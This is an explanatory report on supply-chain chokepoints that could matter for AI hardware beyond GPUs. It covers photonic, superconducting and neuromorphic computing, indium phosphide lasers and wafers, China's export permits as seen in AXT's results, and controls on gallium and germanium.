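# Supply-chain chokepoints in photonic, superconducting and neuromorphic computing

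## What is a supply-chain chokepoint, and what do the new kinds of computer need?

A supply-chain chokepoint is an essential input that few suppliers make and that is slow to replace. A government with authority over those suppliers can stop them from selling the input to a buyer, or track where it goes. The chips that train and run artificial intelligence depend on several such inputs, and the United States has used them to slow China's progress in the field.

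Three other kinds of computer may one day do some of the work of those chips. Photonic computers do some of their arithmetic with light. Superconducting digital computers use circuits that carry current without resistance near 4 kelvin, or about minus 269 degrees Celsius. Neuromorphic chips imitate nerve cells. If any of them became widely used, some of today's chokepoints could matter less, and new ones could form in the supply of lasers, special wafers or refrigerators.

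### Why governments can reach today's AI chips

Most AI work runs on graphics processing units (GPUs) or closely related chips. GPUs were first built for computer graphics and carry out many multiplications at once. Developers need these chips both to train a model, which means adjusting its internal numbers using huge amounts of data, and to serve it, which means running the finished model for users. Hwang (2018) pointed out in *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* that this dependence on chips ties AI to a semiconductor supply chain that governments already influence through industrial and trade policy.

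Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, give four reasons why hardware is easier to govern than the data and algorithms that also go into AI. First, large AI computers are hard to hide because they need so much power and cooling. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts. Second, chips are excludable, meaning that whoever holds one can keep others from using it. Anyone can copy a published algorithm, and the US government failed when it tried to restrict the RSA encryption method in the 1970s. Third, regulators can count chips and measure their speed, which makes limits easy to write. Fourth, a few firms dominate several steps of production, where newcomers face high barriers and output is slow to grow.

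The clearest example of that concentration is extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which prints the finest patterns on a chip. Only the Dutch company ASML sells the machines, which took decades and billions of dollars to develop. Older machines can partly replace them. According to *Securing the AGI Laurel*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, the Chinese manufacturer SMIC used older machines to reach the 7-nanometre generation of chips in 2022, by exposing each wafer several times.

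A foundry is a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs. Taiwan's TSMC leads the foundry market, with a record 72.5% share in the second quarter of 2026, according to figures from the research firm TrendForce reported in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Samsung had 5.9% and SMIC 5.4%. 蘇 (2026) reports in *台積越吃越多！全球晶圓代工產值創新高 市占72.5%稱王* that demand from AI servers kept TSMC's 5/4- and 3-nanometre lines full. These market shares cover all kinds of chips, so they understate TSMC's share of advanced ones, which Sastry and colleagues put at about 90% in 2020 for generations of 10 nanometres and below.

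AI processors also need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data fast enough to keep it busy. SK hynix earned 50% of high-bandwidth memory revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33% and Micron 18%, according to Counterpoint Research figures reported in *Samsung narrows HBM gap with SK hynix* (Jie, 2026). The shares add up to 101% because of rounding.

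Sastry and colleagues acknowledge several limits to governing AI through its hardware. A satellite image may reveal a data centre but not what its computers are doing, and an owner can build underground. Each year, better algorithms reduce the computing needed for a given ability. If developers learn to split training across many small sites, the large and visible ones will matter less. In early 2024, Sastry and colleagues judged that neuromorphic chips served mainly to run finished models and would probably still need the silicon supply chain, that optical computing was mostly speculative, and that better hardware would not remove the need for computing power. Even if they are right, AI might come to depend on hardware from factories over which a given government has no influence.

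### Cutting a rival off, or watching what it buys

The idea that a state can use its position in the world economy as a weapon owes much to Farrell and Newman's *Weaponised interdependence* (2019). They argue that money, messages and goods tend to flow through a few hubs because each newcomer gains most by joining the hub that everybody else already uses. A state with authority over a hub can shut a rival out of the network (the chokepoint effect) or leave it connected and monitor what passes through (the panopticon effect). For a physical input such as a laser or a wafer, the equivalent powers are refusing to ship it and knowing who bought it.

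To exercise either power, a state needs jurisdiction and suitable domestic institutions as well as a good position. Farrell and Newman compare SWIFT, the messaging cooperative through which banks arrange payments, with the internet. By 2016 SWIFT served some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries. The United States and its European allies had the jurisdiction and domestic institutions to demand its records and cut banks off, as long as they agreed. On the internet, the United States could conduct surveillance by requiring American companies to hand over information, but it had no institutions for ordering other states off the network.

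Their theory needs some care when applied to components. They exclude commodities that many suppliers sell without shared infrastructure. A maker of photonic chips stays with its laser supplier because a rival supplier would need years to learn the process and prove its product, not because other chipmakers buy from the same firm. This dependence weakens as other suppliers learn the process.

Denying access speeds up the learning. In *How to Fight an Economic War*, Fishman (2026), a sanctions scholar at the Council on Foreign Relations, gives the example of China's own payment system, which Beijing launched in 2015 after watching American sanctions hit Russia. The system now has about 1,700 participating institutions in more than 120 countries. Fishman calls it an insurance policy rather than a replacement for the dollar. Still, nobody at the hub can watch a customer who has left it, so a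 government that uses its power to deny access will often lose some of its power to observe.

### Six tests for a chokepoint

Most scarce inputs give nobody any leverage. Fishman identifies a chokepoint by three marks: one country, or a group of close allies, holds a dominant share; buyers have no substitute in the short term; and a cut-off hurts the target far more than the country that imposes it. Six questions break these marks down further and add tracking, which matters to governments that want to know where computing power is going.

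1. Is the input essential to the product?
2. How concentrated is supply?
3. Under whose law do the suppliers fall?
4. How long would a replacement take?
5. Can a government track the goods?
6. Who else would a control hurt?

Whether an input is essential depends on the design as much as on the technology. A photonic chip must be able to change the strength of a light beam, but engineers can do this with several materials, so photonic computing as a whole doesn't depend on any one of them. Some inputs are also easier to do without than others. SMIC reached 7 nanometres without EUV machines, which shows that a chipmaker can manage without them for a while if it accepts a slower and more wasteful process.

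For concentration economists have a standard measure, the Herfindahl index (in full, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index). It is the sum of the squared market shares in per cent:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, and a market with many small sellers scores close to zero. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* gives the example of four firms with shares of 30, 30, 20 and 20%, which score 2,600, and classes any market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. EUV machines score 10,000, and high-bandwidth memory scores about 3,900 on shares for the second quarter of 2026. The foundry market as a whole scores between 5,320 and 5,410, depending on how the smaller firms divide the remainder. Counting only the advanced generations, where TSMC had 90% and Samsung 10% in 2020, gives 8,200. The two foundry figures differ mostly because they define the market differently,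 so anyone who quotes the index should say which definition they used.

For a government that wants to impose a control, however, suppliers should be grouped by the country whose law binds them rather than counted as separate firms. SK hynix and Samsung are both South Korean and Micron is American, so a count by home country gives 83² + 18², or about 7,200, nearly twice the figure by firm. The figure by country is also steadier. *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석* (권, 2026) reports an estimate by the investment firm Bernstein, based on export statistics, that Samsung's sales of this type of memory overtook those of SK hynix in the third quarter of 2026, at $8.7 billion against $7.6 billion. This hardly changed South Korea's position. Where suppliers fall under several governments, as they do for AI chips as a whole, those governments have to act together, which Farrell and Newman regard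 as a condition for using a scattered hub at all. The advantage can also shift between countries. By 2025, according to *The Weaponized World Economy* in Foreign Affairs, the United States was itself coming under this kind of pressure.

A high index also doesn't guarantee that a supplier's power will last. At the start of 2020 the United States imported about three quarters of its medical masks from China. That share alone puts the index by country of origin above 5,600. When China held back exports, American shelves emptied. But within a year American factories had quadrupled their output of N95 masks, and Fishman concludes that masks were never a chokepoint. He contrasts them with rare earths, which are metals used in magnets. China refines roughly 90% of them. A typical mine takes nine years to reach production, and even the US Treasury Secretary's hopeful estimate for breaking China's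 hold is two years.

The time test is especially important for young technologies. A part for an experimental computer may have only one maker because it has only three customers. That market has the same concentration score as ASML's, 10,000, but other firms might enter within a year or two if demand grew. The two markets differ in how much a competitor would have to learn and build, which market shares don't measure.

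Tracking is easiest for large, costly objects that sell in small numbers and need regular service from their maker, such as lithography machines. Metals and gases are harder to track because they get mixed and many companies handle them. The new kinds of computer would also weaken two of the properties that Sastry and colleagues rely on. If a machine did the same work on a tenth of the power, inspectors would find it harder to recognise a large AI site by its electricity use. Operations per second, the usual unit for a limit on chips, does not apply neatly to a device that multiplies by dimming a beam of light or adds up pulses as they arrive.

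Restricting rare earth exports can harm the buyer far more than the seller. China earned about $3.4 billion from exports of rare earths and their magnets in 2024. Fishman compares this with an estimate by US Geological Survey researchers that losing 30% of the supply of one of these metals, neodymium, would cut American output by 2.2%, or more than $600 billion. American tariffs on Canada, by contrast, would also have hurt Americans. Canada sends over three quarters of its exports to the United States and cannot quickly sell them elsewhere, but a 25% tariff would have cost American households about $700 each, and Washington ended up exempting most of the trade.

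### How the new computers calculate

Nearly all current AI consists of neural networks, and a neural network spends most of its time on one operation. It takes a list of signals x from one layer, multiplies it by a table of weights W that training has set, and passes the result y to the next layer:

yᵢ = Wᵢ₁x₁ + Wᵢ₂x₂ + … + Wᵢₙxₙ

With n input signals and n output signals, this matrix multiplication takes n² separate multiplications. GPUs do them with transistors and use much of their energy moving the weights in from memory.

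A photonic computer encodes each signal as the brightness of a beam of light. The beam passes through a component that transmits only a fraction of it, and that fraction represents the weight. At the end of each row, a detector collects the beams and produces a current proportional to their sum. Other designs do the same calculation by splitting and recombining beams so that their waves reinforce or cancel each other. The multiplication uses almost no energy, and most of the energy goes into converting electrical signals to light and back. A 128 × 128 array does 16,384 multiplications for 128 conversions in and 128 out, which is efficient as long as the weights stay fixed. But a large model with a billion weights would fill the array about 61,000 times, so the chip has to keep reloading weights from ordinary electronic memory. Noise also limits the accuracy of the sums, and electronics usually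 handles the steps between the multiplications.

Dable-Heath (2024), in *Emerging Computing Paradigms and Future Security Threats*, still describes light-based machines as devices for specific applications. In 2025, a photonic processor from the American company Lightmatter ran several standard neural networks, including a BERT-family language model, at close to the accuracy of electronic chips, so photonic computing can no longer be called "mostly speculative". But these networks are thousands of times smaller than a leading model of 2026, and no major AI developer has said that it trains or serves its models on photonic processors.

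Optical links are different from photonic computers, although the two are often reported together. A link carries data between entirely electronic chips and does no arithmetic. A transceiver at one end turns electrical signals into light for a glass fibre, and a second transceiver at the other end turns the light back into electrical signals. Data centres already buy transceivers by the million, because copper cables lose too much of a fast signal over more than a few metres. Links and photonic computers use some of the same inputs, especially lasers. For now, a government that restricted those lasers would disrupt the networks of ordinary GPU clusters, including some owned by companies in its own country, long before it affected any photonic computer.

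Superconducting digital logic computes with ones and zeros, as ordinary computers do, but its switches are Josephson junctions, each made of two superconductors with a thin barrier between them. It is not quantum computing. A junction carries current with no voltage across it up to a critical current. Pushed slightly past that, it emits one very short voltage pulse, whose height times its duration always equals the same constant of nature, about 2 millivolts times 1 picosecond. A pulse within a clock tick means one, and no pulse means zero. Each switching event uses roughly the critical current times this constant. At a tenth of a milliampere that is 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, on the order of a thousand times less than an ordinary logic gate uses with its wiring, not counting the power for refrigeration. The difficulty is building large circuits. The largest that laboratories have described hold on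 the order of a million junctions, many of them in simple repeating test patterns, while an H100 has 80 billion transistors. Engineers also lack a dense memory that works at 4 kelvin. Of the three kinds of computer, this one is furthest from running a large model, let alone training one.

Neuromorphic hardware keeps memory next to the circuits that compute, as the brain seems to, and so avoids much of the traffic that costs a GPU energy. In many designs artificial neurons exchange short pulses. Each neuron keeps a running total V, which leaks away a little at every step and grows by the weight of each pulse that comes in:

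V(t + 1) = λV(t) + Σⱼ wⱼsⱼ(t)

Here λ is a number just below one, and sⱼ is 1 if neighbour j has fired and 0 otherwise. When V passes a threshold, the neuron fires and V resets to zero. Neurons that receive no pulses do very little work, which accounts for much of the saving. Intel's Hala Point system of 2024 joined 1,152 such chips, for a total of 1.15 billion neurons. IBM's NorthPole chip doesn't use pulses, but it spreads its memory among its computing circuits. In 2024 IBM used 16 NorthPole cards to run a language model with 3 billion weights. Neuromorphic chips are therefore the closest of the three kinds of computer to serving language models, though only small ones. Training is harder because the usual method relies on tiny adjustments, and a pulse either happens or doesn't. Researchers mostly train on GPUs and transfer the result.

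CSIS expects China to invest where American export controls are weak or absent, and mentions neuromorphic computing as an example. This forecast is hard to reconcile with the view of Sastry and colleagues that neuromorphic chips will still come from the silicon supply chain. A new design helps a country get around controls on foundries only if an older factory can make it and it still performs well enough to be useful.

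The inputs below are those that set each kind of computer apart, together with what it goes on sharing with the GPU.

| Kind of computer | Special inputs | What it still shares with GPU systems |
|---|---|---|
| Photonic | Lasers and the indium phosphide wafers under most of them; gallium and germanium for some light sources and detectors; silicon photonics factories; in some designs, thin-film lithium niobate wafers; design software for optical circuits | Electronic chips for control, conversion and memory; advanced packaging |
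| Superconducting digital | Factories that can make Josephson junctions, usually from niobium; refrigerators for 4 kelvin; helium; memory and cabling that work in the cold; design software for pulse logic | Much of the ordinary chipmaking equipment; room-temperature electronics |
| Neuromorphic | For fully digital designs, little beyond the design itself and its software; for some analogue designs, memory cells from less common materials | Foundries, chip design software and often the most advanced production lines |

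## Who controls the lasers and indium phosphide that photonic computers need?

Most photonic computers get their light from lasers built on wafers of indium phosphide (InP), a compound of indium and phosphorus. China refines most of the indium. Japanese companies and a Californian company whose factory is in Beijing together make most of the wafers. Two American companies make most of the advanced lasers. AI data centres need the same lasers for the optical links between their chips, and in 2026 their demand far exceeds what the industry can make.

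### Why silicon cannot supply the light

A semiconductor emits light when one of its electrons drops across the band gap, a range of energies that electrons in the crystal cannot have, and releases the lost energy as a photon. The photon can carry away almost none of the electron's momentum. In indium phosphide (InP), the bottom of the upper band and the top of the lower band lie at the same momentum, so the electron can drop without changing momentum. Physicists call this a direct band gap. In silicon, they lie at different momenta, and the electron can emit light only if a vibration of the crystal takes up the difference at the same moment. That happens so rarely that nearly all the energy turns into heat instead. 许 explains in *InP短缺将比内存更严峻* that silicon can guide, split and modulate light but cannot produce it, so the silicon photonic products of Nvidia, Broadcom, Marvell and Cisco all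 need an InP laser.

The wavelength matters as well. In micrometres it is roughly

λ = 1.24 / E

where E is the photon's energy in electronvolts. InP has a band gap of about 1.34 electronvolts, so the pure crystal emits at about 0.93 micrometres, which silicon absorbs. Optical links and silicon photonic chips mostly use 1.31 or 1.55 micrometres. Laser makers reach these wavelengths by growing thin layers of an alloy of indium, gallium, arsenic and phosphorus on top of the InP wafer. They can mix the alloy so that its atoms have the same spacing as those of the wafer, and the layers then grow without the defects that would ruin a laser. The wafer serves mainly as a template, and a replacement would have to match that spacing or tolerate a mismatch.

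Data-centre engineers are moving optics closer to the processor. Most links today use a pluggable transceiver at the edge of the equipment, often with an electro-absorption modulated laser (EML), which has a built-in shutter for turning data into flashes of light. In co-packaged optics, the converter between electrical and optical signals sits in the same package as the processor or network switch. A silicon component next to the chip turns the data into flashes, so the laser only has to shine steadily. The laser usually sits in a separate module, away from the heat, and one powerful laser feeds several channels. Co-packaged optics therefore replaces the EML with a high-power continuous-wave laser, which 许 describes as harder to make.

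Nvidia says its photonic switches use a quarter as many lasers per port as equivalent pluggable equipment. But one switch can have 512 ports, and the number of ports is growing fast enough to raise total demand for lasers. Photonic computers also need steady, powerful light, because the chip itself encodes the numbers in the beam. Their makers will compete with the makers of co-packaged optics for the same kind of laser. Lumentum, one of the two big American laser companies, expects demand for its most powerful laser chips to rise sharply in the second half of 2027, according to 鲍's *Lumentum电话会*.

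### From zinc ore to laser

Five steps lead from the ore to a working laser, and the leading country changes along the way.

| Step | Leading producers | Where the main plants are |
|---|---|---|
| Refining indium | Smelters, mostly Chinese | China, South Korea, Japan |
| Purifying it for semiconductors | Dowa, JX (both Japanese) | Japan, with some capacity in China |
| Growing crystals and cutting wafers | Sumitomo Electric, JX (both Japanese), AXT (American) | Japan and Beijing |
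| Epitaxy, or growing the laser layers | LandMark, VPEC (both Taiwanese), IQE (British), and laser makers themselves | Taiwan, Britain, the United States |
| Making the lasers | Lumentum, Coherent (both American) | The United States, Japan, Britain, Sweden |

Indium is a by-product, mainly of zinc smelting. Nobody opens a zinc mine for the indium, so output barely responds to its price. Crangle, in *Indium*, the US Geological Survey's yearly summary, estimates that refineries produced 760 tonnes in China in 2025, 180 in South Korea, 65 in Japan, 40 in Canada, 21 in France, 19 in Belgium, 5 in Russia and 1 in Uzbekistan. The Herfindahl index by country is then

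H = 69.7² + 16.5² + 6.0² + 3.7² + 1.9² + 1.7² + … ≈ 5,200

which is nearly three times the threshold for a highly concentrated market. The United States refines no indium from ore and has no government stockpile.

The index overstates China's power over lasers. Most indium goes into the transparent coatings of flat screens, and the laser industry needs very little. A 2-inch indium phosphide wafer 0.35 millimetres thick contains about 2.7 grams of indium. The upper estimate of world demand in 2026 is three million such wafers, which would contain about 8 tonnes of indium, or less than 1% of the amount refined in 2025. Even if manufacturers lost four fifths of their indium in sawing and polishing and recycled none of it, they would need only about 40 tonnes, and Canada refines that much by itself. Refineries outside China could also produce about 250 tonnes more a year than they do now, if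 they can find the raw material.

Indium must be 99.9999% pure to be used in indium phosphide crystals. Japanese companies such as Dowa and JX dominate its purification, but *The Material Crunch* (Zhou, 2026) reports that almost all the indium they purify comes from China. They could buy it elsewhere, but they would have to find new suppliers and test the metal. AXT's Chinese joint venture JinMei began refining high-purity indium in early 2026, which brought another step of the supply chain into China.

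Growing the crystal is much harder to copy. 华尔街见闻's *磷化铟，再发预警* describes the process. Manufacturers put purified indium and phosphorus at opposite ends of a quartz vessel, heat the indium side above 1,062 degrees Celsius and keep the phosphorus at about 560 degrees, where it gives off vapour. The two react to form liquid InP, which cools into a mass of small crystals. Manufacturers melt this again and grow one large crystal from it, under a layer of liquid boron oxide that stops the phosphorus from escaping. They add iron, tin or zinc to set the electrical properties, then slice, polish and clean the crystal. Sumitomo and JX pull the crystal upwards out of the melt. AXT lets it solidify slowly in place, which puts less stress on large crystals. A competitor with the same furnaces would still need years of practice to get as few defects as these companies do.

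Sumitomo, AXT and JX together sell more than 90% of the world's InP substrates, according to Zhou. *China has plenty of indium but not enough InP wafers* (Wang, 2026) puts China's share of finished substrates at about 10%, which fits Zhou's figures only if AXT's Beijing factory counts as American. 华尔街见闻 gives Sumitomo about 40% of the market for high-end semi-insulating wafers. If its share of the whole market is similar, AXT, as the larger of the other two, must have at least a quarter. That would put between a third and a half of the world's supply inside China, where Chinese export law applies regardless of who owns the factory.

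In epitaxy, specialists deposit the light-emitting layers on the wafer from hot gases. This work is even more concentrated than wafer-making, and much of the advanced capacity is in Taiwan. It also depends on deposition equipment from the German company Aixtron, which earned €183.6 million in the third quarter of 2026, up 54% on a year earlier. Semiconductor Today's *Aixtron’s revenue grow 60% in Q3, driven by opto demand* attributes the growth mainly to AI data centres.

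The United States has the strongest position at the last step. According to Zhou, Lumentum and Coherent control more than 80% of the market for high-end InP optical chips. James (2026) reports in *Lumentum CEO warns of impending bottleneck on critical material* that they also have most of the world's InP capacity. The US government has authority over both companies, but not over all their plants. Lumentum makes lasers in Japan and Britain as well as California, and Coherent has production lines in Texas and Sweden. Strict US controls on lasers would be easier to enforce with help from the Japanese, British and Swedish governments.

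### The AXT case

AXT is headquartered in Fremont, California, and listed on Nasdaq, but its wafers come from Tongmei, its subsidiary in Beijing. Zhou writes that AXT moved all its InP wafer production to China years ago to be near the indium. Since then, even the wafers AXT sells to customers in California have been exports from China.

On 4 February 2025, China's Ministry of Commerce and its customs administration issued Announcement No. 10, which imposed export controls that took effect the same day. An English text, *Export Controls Imposed on Tungsten, Tellurium, Bismuth, Molybdenum, and Indium-Related Items* (2025), lists indium phosphide, trimethylindium, triethylindium and the technology for producing them. Trimethylindium and triethylindium supply the indium vapour for epitaxy, so the controls cover two steps of the supply chain. Crangle reports that Chinese exports of unwrought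 indium were 72% lower in September 2025 than a year before, but the announcement alone cannot explain that fall because it required no licence for indium metal.

Exporters need a permit for every customer order, while sales inside China need none. AXT's sales are therefore close to a natural experiment, because the same wafers need a permit only if they leave China. Its InP revenue fell from $9.1 million in the last quarter of 2024 to $3.8 million in the first quarter of 2025 and $3.6 million in the second. The ministry granted the first InP permit in late June. In the third quarter, InP revenue rose to $13.1 million, mostly from customers outside China (*AXT’s Q3 revenue far exceeds guidance*, Semiconductor Today, 2025).

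Like most listed companies, AXT tells investors in advance what revenue to expect. Here are its forecasts and results, in millions of dollars:

| Quarter | Forecast revenue | Actual revenue | Difference from forecast (midpoint) | InP revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | 19–21 | 28.0 | +40% | 13.1 |
| Q4 2025 | 27–30 | 23.0 | −19% | 8.0 |
| Q1 2026 | 26 | 26.9 | +3% | 13.6 |
| Q2 2026 | 34 | 47.6 | +40% | 30.7 |
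| Q3 2026 | at least 66 | 73.4 | +11% | 54.3 |
| Q4 2026 | about 90 | | | |

AXT's fourth quarter of 2025 is the clearest evidence that permits, rather than orders, limited sales. The company had about $20 million of business that already had a permit or didn't need one, and another $7–10 million of wafers in production that it could ship if permits arrived. Its revenue for the quarter was $23 million. Semiconductor Today's *AXT’s Q4/2025 revenue constrained by delay in China export permits* (2026) attributes the shortfall mainly to fewer InP permits than expected. The order backlog grew from $49 million in November to more than $60 million in March.

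The later forecasts are harder to interpret because AXT changed what it counted. For the first and third quarters of 2026, it included only revenue that already had a permit or needed none, so any further permit during the quarter would push the result above the forecast. Demand was also rising steeply, so the good results of 2026 are consistent with faster licensing but aren't a reliable measure of it.

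Sales by region also suggest that the licensing decisions were partly political. North America accounted for about a tenth of AXT's revenue in late 2024 and 1% from the third quarter of 2025 through the first quarter of 2026. Semiconductor Today's *AXT’s revenue grows 17% in Q1 after greater-than-expected export permits* (2026) links the low figure to permit restrictions. Europe's share rose from 12% in the third quarter of 2025 to 21% in the first quarter of 2026. But these figures don't prove that Beijing discriminated against American buyers, because they cover all of AXT's products and an American laser company may have its wafers delivered to a plant or an epitaxy firm in Asia.

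The rule gives the ministry information as well as the power to refuse. Each of AXT's InP permits took about 60 business days in 2025, so customers began to order earlier and disclose more of their plans to save time. Because the ministry approves each order, it can see which laser makers are growing and who supplies them. Farrell and Newman describe the same monitoring power in financial hubs. The ministry has this power only while buyers keep getting their wafers from China.

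AXT made a net profit of $26.8 million in the third quarter of 2026, after a loss of $1.2 million a year earlier, and its backlog passed $500 million, according to Semiconductor Today's *AXT’s revenue grows 162% year-on-year to record $73.4m in Q3*. In April it raised $632.5 million from investors to expand production at Tongmei and develop larger wafers (AXT, 2026). Two American laser makers have paid in advance for supplies. Coherent paid $25.4 million, and Lumentum paid $43.5 million under a contract that runs to the end of 2031. Chinese buyers have also paid in advance, and by the second quarter China accounted for more than half of AXT's revenue, according to Semiconductor Today's *AXT returns to profit, driven by record quarterly revenue from InP*. American money is therefore funding more capacity in China, where the government controls exports.

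In August 2026, companies in the supply chain said China had recently eased some controls on substrates, according to Liu's *Long-term contracts tie up InP capacity due to data center optics demand* (2026). Any easing probably made permits easier to get rather than removing the need for them. In November AXT still described sales inside China as attractive because they needed no export licence, and 中财网's *AXT磷化铟爆发式增长 光互连核心供应商地位夯实* (2026) reported that the permits on which the company's fourth-quarter forecast depended were largely in place. Global Trade Alert's trade-policy database entry, *China* (2025), lists the rule with no end date, but it dates from February 2025 and so does not cover any later change. The ministry could slow the permits again without announcing a new rule.

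### How short is supply in 2026?

Zhou cites an estimate by the research firm Yole that customers want 2.6 to 3.0 million wafers in 2026, counted as 2-inch equivalents, while the industry can effectively make about 0.75 million. The missing share is

gap = 1 − capacity / demand

or 1 − 0.75/2.6 = 71% at the lower estimate of demand and 1 − 0.75/3.0 = 75% at the upper one. For 2025, with demand of 2 million and capacity of 0.6 million, the gap was already 70%.

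These figures probably overstate how many lasers are missing. Lumentum put its own shortfall at 25–30% of customers' needs early in 2026 and then at more than 30%. LightCounting, an optical-industry research firm, estimated in April that demand for transceivers exceeded supply by about 30%. Laser makers could hardly meet 70% of the need for long if wafer makers were meeting only a quarter of it. Customers in a shortage often order more than they will use and place the same order with several suppliers, which inflates demand. The capacity figure looks uncertain too. Zhou gives one Chinese producer, Xinyao, a capacity of 150,000 wafers a year. That would be a fifth of the world total, yet he puts the combined share of all Chinese producers other than Tongmei below a tenth. Much of Xinyao's capacity may be idle or not yet approved by customers, or the two figures may count different things.

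Few doubt that InP is in short supply. Each new generation of transceiver needs more of it. A 1.6-terabit-per-second module typically uses eight optical channels, while an 800-gigabit module uses four, so the faster module needs nearly twice as much InP. Most InP production lines still use wafers 2 to 4 inches across, compared with 12 inches for silicon. Lumentum's chief executive, Michael Hurlston, predicted in July that the InP shortage would become worse than the memory chip shortage. He has an interest in this forecast because Lumentum's share price depends partly on how long the shortage lasts. LightCounting expected the InP shortage to ease by the end of 2026.

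Indium phosphide was still tightly constrained in late November, according to *Inside the indium phosphide squeeze and the optical boom* (Uko, 2026). Early that month, Lumentum reported that its optoelectronic capacity was effectively sold out and that a second big customer for packaged optics had committed to buy more than $5 billion worth (24/7 Wall St., *Lumentum Q1 2027*, 2026).

China's export controls explain much of the disruption to indium phosphide supply in 2025 and some of the delay since, but there would still be a shortage in 2026 without them, because demand has outgrown furnace capacity. In late 2026, AXT was rationing wafers even to its customers inside China, who need no licence. Yang (2026), in *China squeezes InP supplies, jolting US-Taiwan optics chain*, blames the controls for shortages, late licences and soaring prices. Jutta Meier, the chief executive of the British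 epitaxy company IQE, calls access to substrates under export controls one of the industry's main risks.

Large buyers have responded by reserving future output. On 2 March 2026, NVIDIA (2026) announced a $2 billion investment in Lumentum, a purchase commitment worth billions more, and rights to future laser capacity. Lumentum is to build a new factory in the United States. The same day, NVIDIA (2026) announced a $2 billion investment in Coherent on similar terms. Neither agreement is exclusive, but a small photonic computing company that wants high-power lasers in 2027 will have to order from suppliers that have promised much of their output to NVIDIA, the leading GPU maker. In the near term, these contracts may limit such a company more than any government does.

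### Could buyers do without Chinese wafers, or without indium phosphide?

New capacity is the simplest alternative. Sumitomo plans to raise its InP substrate capacity to 3.1 times the present level, and JX intends to spend 120 billion yen to raise its own to seven to ten times. AXT met its goal of doubling capacity in August and wants to double it again in 2027. If Sumitomo had 40% of the 0.6 million wafers of capacity in 2025, AXT had 25% to 40%, and JX had the rest of their combined 90%, the three plans would bring capacity to between 2.1 and 2.8 million wafers a year, close to demand in 2026. More than half of that capacity, and perhaps three quarters, would be in Japan, so Tokyo would have more power over InP wafers than Beijing if the plans succeed. The estimate is rough because the companies may be counting from different years. AXT's own sources also expect the substrate market to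 grow four to six times within three to five years.

The new American plants do less to solve this problem because they make lasers, not wafers. Coherent has moved part of its production to 6-inch wafers, which have four times the area of its older 3-inch wafers and yield a higher share of working devices. It planned to double its internal capacity by mid-2026 and more than double it again by the end of 2027. Nokia acquired an InP factory in California when it bought the network company Infinera, and has since bought a plant in Arizona to convert. All these lines will need to buy substrates, which is presumably why Coherent signed its contract with AXT. In *InP substrates emerge as strategic asset*, Han (2026) sees an opening for Taiwanese companies as the industry moves to 4- and 6-inch wafers and existing suppliers fall behind demand. This kind of expansion is faster than in memory chips,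 where a new factory takes about three years, because existing lines already run the larger wafers.

Gallium arsenide can replace InP in some lasers, so Yang's stronger claim that InP has no substitute in photonics is wrong as a matter of physics. Gallium arsenide also has a direct band gap, and it is already used in many of the lasers for short links inside data centres. Those lasers usually emit at about 0.85 micrometres, which silicon absorbs, but engineers can make gallium arsenide lasers emit near 1.3 micrometres by adding quantum dots, which are islands of indium arsenide. The atoms of indium arsenide are spaced about 7% further apart than those of gallium arsenide. When a manufacturer deposits a very thin layer of indium arsenide on gallium arsenide, the strain makes the layer gather into islands some tens of nanometres wide, whose size and composition set the wavelength. The islands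 also trap electrons before they can reach a defect in the crystal, so these lasers tolerate heat and imperfect material well. The Japanese company QD Laser sells them, and the American start-up Quintessent has worked with the foundry Tower Semiconductor to combine them with silicon photonic chips.

Quantum-dot lasers cannot yet replace indium phosphide lasers on a large scale. The dots amplify light weakly, which makes high power harder to reach, and they work much better near 1.3 micrometres than at 1.55. Few companies make them, and a data-centre operator would want long reliability tests before buying millions. Switching to them would still leave buyers exposed to Chinese export controls, because they are made on gallium arsenide, which China has required licences to export since August 2023. AXT received fewer of those licences than it wanted in early 2026.

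Photonic computers have a wider choice of light sources than optical links, because a computer's light may never leave the machine, whereas a link's wavelength must suit its fibre and the equipment at the other end. Silicon nitride circuits carry visible light, and semiconductors other than indium phosphide (InP) make good lasers for it. Microsoft's 2025 analogue optical computer used an array of micro-LEDs instead of lasers. Designs that use ordinary silicon photonics do need something like an InP laser, but in small numbers. A 2-inch wafer has an area of about 2,000 square millimetres. If each high-power laser takes up one square millimetre and half of them work, one wafer yields about a thousand. A designer can split each laser's beam among many channels, so a few dozen wafers might supply a young photonic computer company for years. A government trying to cut off such a company would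 have to find tens of thousands of tiny lasers in a trade that ships millions.

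## How far do China's controls on gallium and germanium reach?

China produces 99% of the world's newly extracted gallium and most of its germanium. It has restricted exports of both since 2023, which has raised prices and rerouted trade. But photonic hardware needs so little of either metal that its makers can outbid most other buyers.

### Where the two metals go

Gallium is used in gallium arsenide lasers and in gallium nitride power chips, which reduce the supply voltage to the low levels processors need. Silicon power chips can do the same job, but gallium nitride withstands stronger electric fields, so its transistors can be smaller and waste less energy.

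Germanium detects light in silicon photonic chips. A material absorbs a photon only if the photon's energy is at least as large as the material's band gap, and silicon's gap is too wide for the 1.31- and 1.55-micrometre light in most of these chips. Germanium absorbs strongly up to about 1.55 micrometres, and manufacturers can grow it directly on silicon from germane, a gas of germanium and hydrogen. Photonic computers need such detectors to read out their sums.

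Optical fibre contains germanium too. Germanium dioxide in the core slows light slightly more than the surrounding glass does, so rays that strike the boundary at a shallow angle reflect back inside. Tolcin's *Germanium*, a yearly summary from the US Geological Survey (USGS), ranks fibre as the largest American use, ahead of infrared lenses. Makers of photonic chips therefore compete for germanium with cable manufacturers and armed forces.

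### Licences, a ban and its suspension

Since 1 August 2023, Chinese exporters have needed a licence to export gallium or germanium to any country, and have had to tell the commerce ministry who will use the metal. On 3 December 2024, a day after Washington tightened its chip controls, the ministry issued Announcement No. 46. The first clause bars exports of dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses) to American military users or for military purposes. The second bars, in principle, any sale of gallium or germanium items to the United States. The announcement also applies to "any organization or individual of any country or region", as CSIS's *Beyond Rare Earths* points out, so a Japanese dealer who resells Chinese gallium to an American buyer could be violating Chinese law.

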